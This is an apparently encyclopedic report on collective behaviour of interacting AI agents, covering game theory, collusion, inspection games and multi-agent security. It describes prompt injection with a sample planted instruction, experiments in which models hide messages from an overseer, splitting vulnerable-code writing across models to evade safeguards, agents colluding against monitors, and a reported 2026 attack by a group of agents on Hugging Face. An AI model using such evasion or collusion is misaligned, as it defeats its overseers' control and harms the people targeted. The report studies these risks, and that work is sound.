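# Collective behaviour of interacting AI agents that nobody designed: equilibria, emergence and security

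## What interacting AI agents are, and what counts as group behaviour nobody designed

The study of collective behaviour in AI agents draws on game theory, computer security and the science of complex systems. It covers what happens when AI programs that act on their own, often for different owners, share a market, a network or a computer. The programs respond to one another, and the group can settle into patterns that none of the owners planned. Most of these programs run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Until recently the concern was largely about the future. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, knew of no case in which such programs had come to act as a single collective agent. The concern became practical in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that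 hosts AI models.

### Agents and the places where they meet

In this report, an agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory so that it can act over many steps towards a goal. Software turns some of the model's text into actions, such as searching the web or editing a file, and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces the next step. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds no settled definition of "agent", and its own, looser definition covers any system that pursues a goal for a user with the help of outside tools.

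Each agent acts on behalf of somebody, called the principal in the literature, who gives it its goal. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, found no software agents that set their own goals without some overall goal from their developers. So when a group of agents does something odd, the agents usually have ordinary individual goals and no goal as a group.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more agents that decide independently, may hold private information, and affect one another through messages or changes to a shared environment. This covers both a team of agents that one company builds for one task and a crowd of agents that belong to strangers and have competing aims.

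Agents interact most visibly by sending each other messages. Google and several partners have published the Agent2Agent protocol, a common format that lets agents from different vendors find one another and pass work along. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as open questions how agents with different principals can verify and trust one another, and who is responsible when a chain of ten agents causes harm.

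In a market, agents can interact without exchanging messages, because each can react to the other's prices. Hammond and colleagues recount how two simple pricing bots on Amazon ended up listing a biology textbook for $24 million in 2011. Interaction through shared files and machines is even less visible. One agent leaves a note, a changed setting or a piece of code, and another reads or runs it hours later. Neither needs any record that the other exists, and an operator who monitors only messages will miss the interaction.

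### One game, with its payoffs and its equilibrium

Game theory is the simplest way to describe agents whose results depend on one another. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how well the outcome serves that player's goal. For example, two agents, A and B, might run jobs on the same server. Each can hold back ("cooperate") or grab all the processor time it can get ("defect"), and each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

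| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets more by defecting either way, so being unsure what B will do makes no difference. If B cooperates with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* from defecting, which is always larger. The same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

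Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player gains by changing only its own. A player who switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 to 0. The concept describes where self-interested play settles without assuming that anyone chose or likes the outcome, so it suits group behaviour that nobody designed.

Some games have several equilibria. When everybody drives on the same side of the road, no driver gains by switching, so driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria. The side a population settles on is a convention, which each driver follows because the others do.

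### Emergent, designed, or merely alike

Darius and colleagues call a system's behaviour emergent when it arises from the interaction of its components and cannot be deduced or explained from the behaviour of the single components. Read strictly, the second condition rules out too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of the Amazon bots always asked 1% less than its rival and the other always asked 25% more. Each rule makes some commercial sense. Together they multiply the price by about 1.24 (0.99 × 1.25) each round, so a $100 book passes $20 million in fewer than 60 rounds. Neither rule alone is enough to predict this, but a strict reading would exclude it because anyone who knows both rules can work it out.

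A more usable definition of emergent behaviour is therefore a group pattern that no agent was instructed to produce and that depends on the agents' interaction. The textbook price meets both conditions.

Designed teamwork does not meet the first condition. CodeMender, a Google DeepMind system that repairs security flaws in software, has a dedicated agent that criticises each proposed patch before a human reviews it. The result depends on interaction, but somebody planned that interaction. Whether a pattern does good or harm does not affect whether it counts. Conventions that nobody designed can be very useful, and Darius and colleagues point out that good behaviour in every component does not guarantee good behaviour in the whole.

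Agents that merely act alike fail the second part, but they are much easier to misclassify. If a thousand copies of one model receive the same news and the same prompt, many of them will sell the same share on the same morning. No agent has influenced another, even though the sales look coordinated. They have a common cause in the model, the prompt and the news. Hammond and colleagues note that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, so correlation alone does not show that agents have interacted. An experimenter can test for interaction by cutting the channel between the agents and seeing whether the pattern survives, but an investigator who arrives after the event usually cannot. Behaviour that starts from a common cause can also turn into interaction, as happens when the sales push the price down and the agents start to react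 to the price.

Similar agents can do damage even when they don't influence each other. A few companies train the models that most agents run on, so one flaw can show up in many places at once. Policing the messages between agents would not help with this, but using a wider variety of models would.

### What is peculiar to language-model agents

Economists and computer scientists studied interacting programs long before language models. One difference now is that a developer can pay once to train a model and then run millions of copies of it. This makes large groups cheap, and it means an agent will often interact with others very similar to itself.

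Suppose that two near-copies play the prisoner's dilemma and make the same choice with probability *q*. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects a payoff of 3*q* from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q* from defecting. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality in 1983, and philosophers know the general theory behind it as evidential decision theory. Hammond and colleagues list the idea as a direction for research. The objection is that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, so defecting still gives the higher payoff whatever the copy does, as the table shows. Predicting a group's behaviour depends less on settling this dispute than on knowing how models choose when they face a copy, which only experiments can show.

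Language-model agents also communicate in a new way. Conventional distributed software sends messages in fixed formats that another program can check field by field. Language-model agents can send each other anything they can phrase, which lets them handle tasks nobody foresaw but also lets a message contain information that a monitor doesn't notice. In an experiment by Sumeet Motwani and colleagues, described by Hammond and colleagues, one model had to hide a secret in innocent-looking text so that a second model could recover it without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 showed no such ability. The researchers told the sender to hide the secret, so the experiment measures an ability and gives little evidence of when agents would use it unasked. The models tested are also several generations old, and the newer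 ones did better.

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, with nothing to reliably mark which is which. If a web page contains the sentence "forward this mailbox to the following address", an agent may treat that sentence as an instruction rather than as data. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* expects it to become systemic as agents take in more web pages, emails and replies from other software. What an agent reads can thus change the goal it pursues in the middle of a task, and in a group, much of what each agent reads comes from the other agents.

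### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of such groups by asking what the agents' goals are and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one experiment, researchers trained one driving model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. In 40 simulated scenes, models without this training failed to clear a path 2 times, while the mismatched pair failed 31 times. The training made this result almost inevitable, so the experiment shows how badly conflicting conventions can disrupt coordination, but not how often such conflicts would arise.

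Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap. The word is broader here than in ordinary speech and covers any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making any other worse off, such as mutual defection in the table above. For example, a personal assistant might book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is convenient for the user if few people have such an assistant, but if everyone has one, the restaurants fill up with bookings that won't be used and nobody can get a table.

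Collusion is cooperation within a group when people outside it need its members to compete. The same table can describe two sellers if "cooperate" means a high price and "defect" means a low one. The sellers still prefer 3 each to 1 each, but their customers, who are not in the table, want them to get 1 each. After German petrol stations adopted automatic pricing software around 2017, margins over wholesale prices rose by 28% in markets with two sellers and by 9% across markets with any competition, according to a study by Assad and colleagues that Hammond and colleagues cite. They read this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted to collude tacitly, keeping prices high without any agreement. This is the best-known field case, but the programs were not language models, and higher margins alone do not show whether they had learned to respond to one another's prices or had only become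 better at predicting how the same customers would behave.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating. The other two failures, conflict and collusion, come from incentives, which more capable agents may pursue more effectively.

### Security with an attacker and without one

Writers on agent groups use "security" in two senses. The more familiar one concerns attackers who exploit the interaction between agents. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* studies an attacker who takes over one agent and uses it to steer the rest through malicious instructions that pass from agent to agent. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports earlier work in which a single faulty or hostile agent set off cascades of failure. Resilience in that work varied sharply with the group's hierarchy and improved when some agents were assigned to review or challenge the others.

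Harm can also arise from the interaction itself, without an attacker. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give the case of an agent with access to confidential records that writes a summary for an agent without access. The summary may let the second agent reconstruct what the records contain, even though it never opens them and nobody breaks a rule. Facts can also be lost as agents pass text along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and tested after each round whether the text still answered ten factual questions. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, though nothing in the chain was meant to deceive. Some of the styles, such as a humorous one, invite loss of detail, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly facts would be lost in ordinary use.

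Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose a field, multi-agent security, that would cover both senses. Their central claim is that security in these systems is non-compositional, meaning that a group can be insecure even when every member is secure. The clearest evidence they cite comes from Jones and colleagues, who split the writing of vulnerable code between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one whose safeguards they had removed. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the two together succeeded 43% of the time. Only one of the models was safe in any strong sense, but the result does show that testing each model separately can miss what they do together. A human adversary divided the work between them, so the result does not show that agents can find this method by themselves.

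They therefore object that AI safety research mostly examines one model at a time. A developer can test a model thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still learn little about how a thousand copies will behave in a market with someone else's agents.

They argue that ordinary cybersecurity tools rely on assumptions that don't hold for agents. Access controls depend on stable identities, but many agents borrow the credentials of a human user or a service, and after a few delegations nobody can tell which agent did what. Digital signatures prove where a message came from, but not whether it is true or contains a hidden instruction. Intrusion monitors look for known adversaries or overtly malicious content, but the harmful step may be an ordinary sentence from a legitimate agent.

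The charge is somewhat exaggerated. Security engineers have long assumed the worst about compromised machines, including that they all work together, and the leak through a summary is a version of a problem that computer scientists described in the 1970s. But the older models deal poorly with agents that contribute to harm without being compromised. The agenda is also, by its own account, anticipatory. It describes threats that the structure of these systems makes possible, many of which have not yet been widely observed.

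Its open questions are mostly about engineering, such as how to design shared environments that limit the worst case, trace a piece of information through many agents, contain a failure and attribute it afterwards. Nearly every answer has a drawback. For example, one obvious defence against hidden messages is to paraphrase everything agents send each other. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a trial of this in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Without paraphrasing, 15 of 50 attempts to build a small program fully succeeded. The number fell to 4 with a simple paraphrasing method and 3 with one that took account of context, and some capacity for covert messages remained.

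## What game theory predicts, and which of its assumptions language-model agents break

Checking what agents do costs money, whether the operator paraphrases their messages or reads their logs. The operator therefore has to choose how often to check, and an attacker who can guess how often will adapt. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, which gives a precise prediction that most people find surprising.

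### How often to inspect, and how often to attack

Suppose a defender can either inspect an agent's run or let it pass. An inspection lowers the defender's payoff by 1 and always stops an attack. A missed attack lowers the defender's payoff by 10. The attacker gains 4 if the attack goes unseen and loses 6 if the defender catches it. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. In the table, the defender's payoff comes first.

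| | Attacker attacks | Attacker holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender inspects** | −1, −6 | −1, 0 |
| **Defender does not inspect** | −10, 4 | 0, 0 |

No cell in this table is an equilibrium. If the defender always inspects, the attacker does not attack. Inspecting then wastes money, so the defender stops, and attacking becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side picks at random with fixed probabilities. A player is willing to randomise only when both of its options have the same expected payoff, so each side's probabilities must make the other side indifferent between its options.

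If the attacker attacks with probability *a*, the defender loses 1 by inspecting and an average of 10*a* by not inspecting. These losses are equal when *a* is 0.1. If the defender inspects with probability *c*, the attacker expects 4(1 − *c*) − 6*c* = 4 − 10*c* from attacking and 0 from holding off. These payoffs are equal when *c* is 0.4. In equilibrium, the attack rate is therefore 10% and the inspection rate is 40%.

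If the attacker's penalty rises from 6 to 16, attacking is worth 4 − 20*c*. This is zero when *c* is 0.2, so the inspection rate halves. The attack rate stays at 10% because it depends only on the defender's costs. The share of runs with a successful attack rises from 6% to 8% because the defender inspects less often. An operator can reduce attacks by making inspection cheaper. At a cost of 0.5 per inspection, the attack rate falls to 5%.

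This result assumes that neither side can commit in advance. If the defender can credibly announce that it will inspect slightly more than 40% of runs, the attacker does best by never attacking, and the defender's average loss falls from 1 per run to about 0.4. A higher penalty does help in this case, because a lower inspection rate is then enough to deter the attacker. Games like this, in which one side commits first and the other responds, are called Stackelberg games. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes an early use in security, the ARMOR system that Pita and colleagues deployed at Los Angeles International Airport.

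Both versions need a defender that can randomise, which language models don't do reliably. In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024), a model failed to play rock-paper-scissors with the equilibrium probabilities of one third each. When the prompt asked it to choose in code, it wrote a program that drew its move at random. An agent with tools can do the same, so the weakness is easy to fix once somebody notices that the task calls for randomness. An agent that instead chooses which runs to audit by its own judgement may leave a pattern that an attacker can learn.

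### Repetition makes cooperation possible, along with much else

In the prisoner's dilemma between two agents on one server, game theory predicts that both grab processor time and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. The prediction changes if the same two agents meet repeatedly. The discount factor δ is the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round.

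Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ, that is, when δ is at least 0.5. The threat is also credible, because once both agents always defect, neither gains by cooperating alone.

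If δ is the chance of another round, a value of 0.5 means that the agents play only two rounds on average. Cooperation is therefore possible even in a short relationship, as long as the agents don't know when it will end. If they know which round is the last, both will defect in it because nothing can follow. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

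Cooperation of this kind also needs memory. An agent that starts each task with an empty context cannot punish past defection unless a log or a reputation score preserves the history. Permanent retaliation is also brittle, because one misread message can end cooperation for good.

The repeated game has many other equilibria. By the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough and the game has no known end, every set of average payoffs that meets two conditions can arise in some equilibrium. The players must be able to produce the payoffs by some sequence of choices, and each player must get more than the others could hold it down to.

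In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can always secure 1 by defecting. Suppose both agents cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds A defects while B cooperates. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. A exploits B half the time, but B still does better than under permanent mutual defection, so patient agents can sustain this arrangement too.

The folk theorem allows too many equilibria to predict which one agents will reach, even when their payoffs and patience are known. Fair cooperation, steady exploitation and permanent mutual defection are all equilibria. The theorem does show that giving agents separate goals may not stop them from coordinating. Tacit collusion on prices follows the same logic.

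### Shared signals, learning and the limits of Nash equilibrium

Agents can also coordinate within a single round if they observe a common signal. Suppose two agents need the same machine, and each can go ahead or wait. An agent that goes ahead gets 5 if the other waits, but if both go ahead, the machine crashes and both get 0. An agent that waits always gets 1. In two equilibria, one agent always goes ahead and the other always waits. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each goes ahead 80% of the time, because going ahead then gets 5 × 0.2 = 1 on average, the same as waiting. In that equilibrium, the agents crash the machine in 64% of rounds and average 1 each.

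Now suppose both agents can see a coin toss that decides who uses the machine. The agent whose turn it is to wait gets 1 by waiting and would get 0 by going ahead. The other agent gets 5 by going ahead and would get 1 by waiting. So neither gains by ignoring the coin, the machine never crashes, and the agents average 3 each.

Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium, a rule for drawing combinations of actions at random such that no agent, knowing only the action recommended to it, gains by doing something else. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which each agent's action is drawn independently. Nobody has to design the signal. A timestamp or the order of entries in a shared log can serve as one, and the agents would stay coordinated even if an operator cut off all messages between them. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, however, mutual defection remains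 the only correlated equilibrium, because defecting gives each agent a higher payoff whatever the signal implies about the other.

Learning can also lead agents towards correlated equilibrium. Suppose an agent works out how much more it would have earned if it had waited on every occasion when it went ahead. Game theorists call this missed gain regret. A no-regret learner, in the sense used here, adjusts its behaviour so that its average regret for every such swap of one action for another shrinks to zero. If all the agents in a game learn this way, the overall frequencies with which they play each combination of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. Their shared history coordinates their actions, as the coin did. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published a simple procedure with this property in 2000.

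Nash equilibrium has no comparable guarantee. In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell studied uncoupled learning, in which an agent's adjustments do not depend on the other agents' payoffs. They proved that no rule in a broad class of uncoupled rules leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Rules that search at random can eventually reach one, but may take a very long time when there are many agents. Agents with different owners rarely know one another's goals, so uncoupled learning is a realistic assumption for them.

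Even an analyst who knows all the payoffs may be unable to compute a Nash equilibrium. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that the problem is complete for the complexity class PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but finding it may take exponentially many steps. *LLM Active Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers widely conjecture that no efficient method exists. If so, there is little reason to expect a large group of agents to find an equilibrium that the best algorithms cannot.

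Finding an equilibrium is hard only in the worst case, and the inspection game above took a few lines to solve. Games in which one side's gain is the other's loss are also easy, and a correlated equilibrium of any game can be found quickly from its full payoff table. Correlated equilibrium is therefore the more plausible prediction for large groups of agents that learn as they go, though it rules out fewer outcomes. Whether language-model agents learn like no-regret learners is an empirical question. Their weights usually stay fixed during deployment, so anything they learn has to fit into their context or their notes.

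### Copies of one model, and agents that read each other's code

Copies of one model can make correlated choices without any signal. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) points out that agents on the same foundation model share part of their reasoning, and leaves an equilibrium concept for this case to future research. Aumann's correlated equilibrium doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that when one agent disobeys the signal, the others keep obeying it. With near-copies, whatever leads one to disobey will probably lead the other to do the same.

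Similarity between agents can help or hurt them. Two copies that always match get either 3 each or 1 each in the prisoner's dilemma, so neither can exploit the other. In the game with one machine, two copies with identical inputs and no randomness either crash it or both wait, the two worst outcomes for the pair. To do better, they need something that differs between them, such as an identification number or separate random draws.

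An agent that could read the other's code would not have to guess how similar they are. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this case in 2004, with each player submitting a program that takes the other player's program as input and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues use his simplest example, CliqueBot, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 3 each in the prisoner's dilemma. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

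CliqueBot is fragile because one extra space in the other program makes it defect. A sturdier program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, this looks circular, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, solves this problem. Roughly, it says that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. If there were a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The theorem implies that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate as long as the limit on proof length is high enough. No program can exploit DupocBot, because DupocBot never cooperates without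 a proof that the other program will cooperate.

When agents can read each other's code, the problem of too many equilibria returns. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a folk theorem for program games, under which conditional programs can sustain in one round outcomes that would otherwise require repeated play. Duclaux and colleagues also found many equilibria with just eight programs, in a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Some equilibria gave both players 2, others gave both 0, and one gave both 1.5.

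Real agents rarely see each other's full code, so Duclaux and colleagues also study the case where each program receives only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. They prove that if both players can always change what their program does without changing what the other side observes, the stable outcomes (leaving randomisation aside) are exactly those of the ordinary game. Black-box testing has this weakness, because an agent that behaves well on every test input can still do anything on other inputs if it can tell the two apart.

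In their experiments, an equilibrium could sustain more cooperation as transparency rose, except in narrow ranges at low transparency. They are concerned with agents that are supposed to check one another, where cooperation means collusion against the overseer. An operator of such agents may want them to know less about each other.

Current systems can do some of this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. That model is now old. The test was fairly easy, because the opponent was simple and none of the strategies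 had been written to mislead a reader.

In a second experiment, agents built on the Kimi K2 model wrote programs and revised them over ten rounds, reading each other's previous version each time. Agents told to deceive did not score much better than their opponents. But the programs were short scripts. An agent's own behaviour comes from billions of model weights and a prompt, and nobody can yet prove from these how it will act. Program equilibrium therefore applies much more to the code that agents write and commit to than to the agents themselves.

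### Players, actions, payoffs and best responses

A payoff table requires a fixed list of players. But agents can start other agents, and one model may act for many clients, so it is often unclear whether the player is the agent, the model, its developer or the principal. Sometimes the answer does not affect the predicted equilibria. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) models populations in which a few language models instruct the players, and one model can instruct players in several roles. If the game is played only once, the equilibria among the models lead to exactly the mixed Nash equilibria of the original game. This theorem does not automatically extend to repeated games, where a model behind several players has more opportunity to coordinate them. *CoopEval* (2026) treats the choice of which model to deploy as the player's strategy, which suits a company that picks a model and then leaves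 it to act.

The table also requires the analyst to know the possible actions. *LLM Active Alignment* treats a language-model agent's action as a whole policy, which maps prompts and histories to probabilities over text. Nobody can list such policies. In the inspection game, the 10% figure depends on the attacker having only two options. If the attacker can also write a message that persuades the inspecting agent not to inspect, the figure no longer applies.

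Game theory also assumes that payoffs stay fixed. Zhu (2025) argues in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* that in security they often change, because new vulnerabilities and defences keep altering what each side can do and gain. Prompt injection can even replace an agent's goal.

Even when the goal stays the same, a model may respond to something other than the payoffs in the table. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplies every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same factor and has GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten rounds in English and in Vietnamese. Neither scaling nor translation changes the game's equilibria, so if a model's behaviour shifts with either, it is responding to something the table leaves out.

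The last assumption is that each player best-responds, choosing the strategy with the highest payoff given what the others do. Working out a best response takes computing power, which costs money. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass therefore proposed a computational Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching to another algorithm once the cost of running it is deducted. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* recommends this concept for security games. It accounts for agents that calculate too little, but not for agents that seem to act against their own interest. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that some agents in the attack on Hugging Face ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

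Such behaviour may mean that the agents did not best-respond, or that they best-responded to payoffs other than those an outsider would assign them. An analyst cannot tell which from behaviour alone, because almost any action is a best response to *some* payoffs. The analyst also needs independent evidence of what the agents were pursuing, from their training, instructions or recorded reasoning.

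### Games over prompts

Zhu addresses these difficulties by defining games in which a player's strategy is to choose a prompt instead of an action. A fixed language model turns the prompt, together with the player's private information, into probabilities over actions. A pair of prompts is an equilibrium if neither player could raise its expected payoff by switching to another of its available prompts. If each player has a finite list of prompts and may randomise over it, Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, as it does in ordinary finite games.

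A player who can act only by prompting a model has a limited choice of strategies, because the model will not produce every possible pattern of behaviour. Against a fixed opponent, this player can never do better than one who can choose any probabilities over actions. Against an opponent who responds, having more prompts to choose from can even leave a player worse off.

Zhu illustrates the idea with rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1. An attacker and a defender have five prompts each. Zhu presents one pair of prompts as an equilibrium, but by his own numbers it is not one. In that pair, the attacker mimics its opponent, playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the defender's prompt gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Both sides average 0, but the defender would average 0.02 by switching to a prompt that gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

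A different pair of prompts from the same lists still supports the point. The attacker chooses its moves uniformly at random, and the defender keeps the prompt that favours paper. An unrestricted attacker would answer with scissors and win 0.4 per round on average. But none of the attacker's five prompts makes it play scissors more often than rock, so none earns more than 0 on average. The defender also averages 0 with every prompt, because the attacker plays uniformly. The pair is therefore an equilibrium over prompts but not over actions. An outsider who saw only the moves would wonder why the attacker never exploited the defender's bias towards paper.

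The approach usefully describes a choice that principals really make. Its weakness is assuming that players control their own prompts, because agents that read one another's output partly write one another's prompts. Zhu also doesn't name a model that produced the probabilities in the example, so the example illustrates the definition but isn't evidence about how models play. To apply the definition, somebody has to run the models and measure what each prompt produces.

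### Estimating the payoff table from simulated runs

Empirical game-theoretic analysis starts with that measurement. Economists and computer scientists have used it for more than twenty years, mostly for auctions and financial markets that are too complicated to solve on paper. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) explains it with an example of three bidders competing for three goods in successive sealed-bid auctions.

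The analyst builds a simulator of the setting and picks a few strategies to compare. In the example, each strategy is to bid a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value that the next good would add to the bidder's holdings. The analyst then runs every distinct combination of strategies many times, here 10,000, and records the average payoffs. Part of the result looks like this.

| One bidder's fraction | Payoff if both others bid 0.3 | Payoff if both others bid 0.5 | Payoff if both others bid 0.7 |
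|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 51.5 | 36.9 | 28.0 |
| **0.5** | 44.2 | 36.8 | 29.9 |
| **0.7** | 28.9 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

The analyst then solves this table like any other. If all three bid 0.3, each gets 51.5, and a bidder who switches alone drops to 44.2 or 28.9, so this is an equilibrium, and the only one in the full table. If all three bid 0.5, a bidder who switches alone to 0.3 gains only 0.1.

The last step is to look for strategies that the table omits. A search procedure, now often reinforcement learning, finds the strategy that does best against the current equilibrium. The analyst adds it to the table, runs the new combinations and solves again, repeating the process until the possible gain from a new strategy is negligible. In the auction, a bidder who switches from 0.3 to 0.4 gets about 50.5, so the equilibrium still holds after 0.4 is added. The table doesn't include 0.2, which would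 be the natural fraction to try next because the equilibrium is at the lowest fraction tested.

Adding strategies to the analysis does not always bring its prediction closer to equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues give a game with four strategies, which the analyst adds one at a time. The possible gain from switching to a missing strategy rises from 3 to 4 to 5, then falls to 0 when the last is added. An analyst who stopped at three strategies would have a prediction that looked stable but was further from equilibrium than the first one.

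The method works well even when the simulations are noisy. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove that with enough runs, every equilibrium of the simulated game is very probably an approximate equilibrium of the estimated game, and that approximate equilibria of the estimated game are also approximate equilibria of the simulated one. If every payoff estimate is accurate to within 0.1, a player at a true equilibrium can appear to gain at most 0.2 by switching strategies, because the estimates of its current payoff and of the alternative may each be off by 0.1. A gap as small as the 0.1 in the auction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how precise the estimates are.

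The size of the game is a harder problem. Three interchangeable bidders with three strategies produce 10 distinct combinations. Ten agents with ten strategies produce 92,378, which at 10,000 runs each requires more than 900 million simulations. This is feasible for simple bidding rules, but it takes a great deal of computation for language-model agents, which may need hundreds of steps per run. Checking a proposed equilibrium takes far fewer simulations, because the analyst needs only the combinations in which one agent deviates. There are nine of these if all ten agents use the same strategy.

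Researchers have begun to apply the method to language models. *Game of Phones* (2026) simulates calls between a scammer and a "baiter" who tries to waste the scammer's time, and estimates a payoff for each pairing of their strategies. The equilibrium gives the scammer's expected payoff per turn when both sides play optimally. A value near zero means the two are evenly matched. The researchers can also compare how often a model uses each strategy with how often it would at equilibrium. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) estimates a payoff table for pricing strategies in the same way.

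These estimates help more with unknown payoffs than with unknown actions, because the search for new strategies covers only what the simulator allows. If the simulator has no way for a baiter to call the scammer's bank, or for an agent to leave its sandbox, those strategies will never appear in the table, however many times it is run. The estimates are also specific to the models in the simulation, so an update to one model can change every entry in its row.

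## Models of large populations, and ways to tell whether a group acts as one

A hundred interchangeable agents with ten strategies each can produce more than 4 trillion distinct combinations, too many to estimate a payoff table by simulation. Models of large populations leave out payoffs. Instead, each agent follows a simple rule for reacting to the others, and the analyst works out how the whole group behaves as a result. This explains little about why any one agent acts as it does, but it shows how a small change in the agents, or in what they can observe, changes the group's behaviour.

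### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the best-known model of this kind in 1978, with riots as his main example. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be acting before that person joins in. Suppose 100 agents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The agent with threshold 0 acts on its own. The agent with threshold 1 then joins, those two prompt the agent with threshold 2 to join, and the chain continues until all 100 are acting.

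If the agent with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first agent still acts, but nobody follows because no agent has a threshold of 1. One agent acts instead of 100, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. An observer would probably conclude that the first group was full of troublemakers and the second was well behaved, even though 99 of the 100 agents are the same in both.

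Granovetter's reasoning works for any set of thresholds. Let F(x) be the share of agents that will act next if a share x is acting now. The group settles at the lowest share where F(x) = x. The result depends on the whole distribution of thresholds, especially any gap near the bottom.

Copies of one model probably have similar thresholds, which removes the chain of small steps. If 100 copies all have a threshold of 5, none of them acts first, but any accident that starts five of them brings in the other 95. A language model's output is partly random, so suppose each copy also has a 1% chance of acting unprompted. Five or more copies will then start this way in about 0.3% of runs with a group of 100 and about 97% of runs with a group of 1,000, so a developer who tested only the smaller group would rarely see it happen.

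This calculation assumes that agents respond to the *number* of others acting. If they respond to the share instead, five agents in a group of 100 are equivalent to 50 in a group of 1,000, and the larger group is safer. Real agents also lack a fixed threshold, since their willingness to join depends on the prompt and on the reasons other agents give. Experimenters must therefore measure how agents respond at several group sizes before applying the model.

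### Behaviour that spreads like an epidemic

In a threshold model, an agent adopts a behaviour once enough others have, whereas in an epidemic model each exposure has its own chance of causing adoption. Suppose each agent that adopts a behaviour posts one message about it. The average number of new adopters per adopter, which epidemiologists call R, is then the number of readers per message times the chance that a reader adopts. With 200 readers and a 1% chance, R is 2, so one adopter leads on average to two more, then four, then eight.

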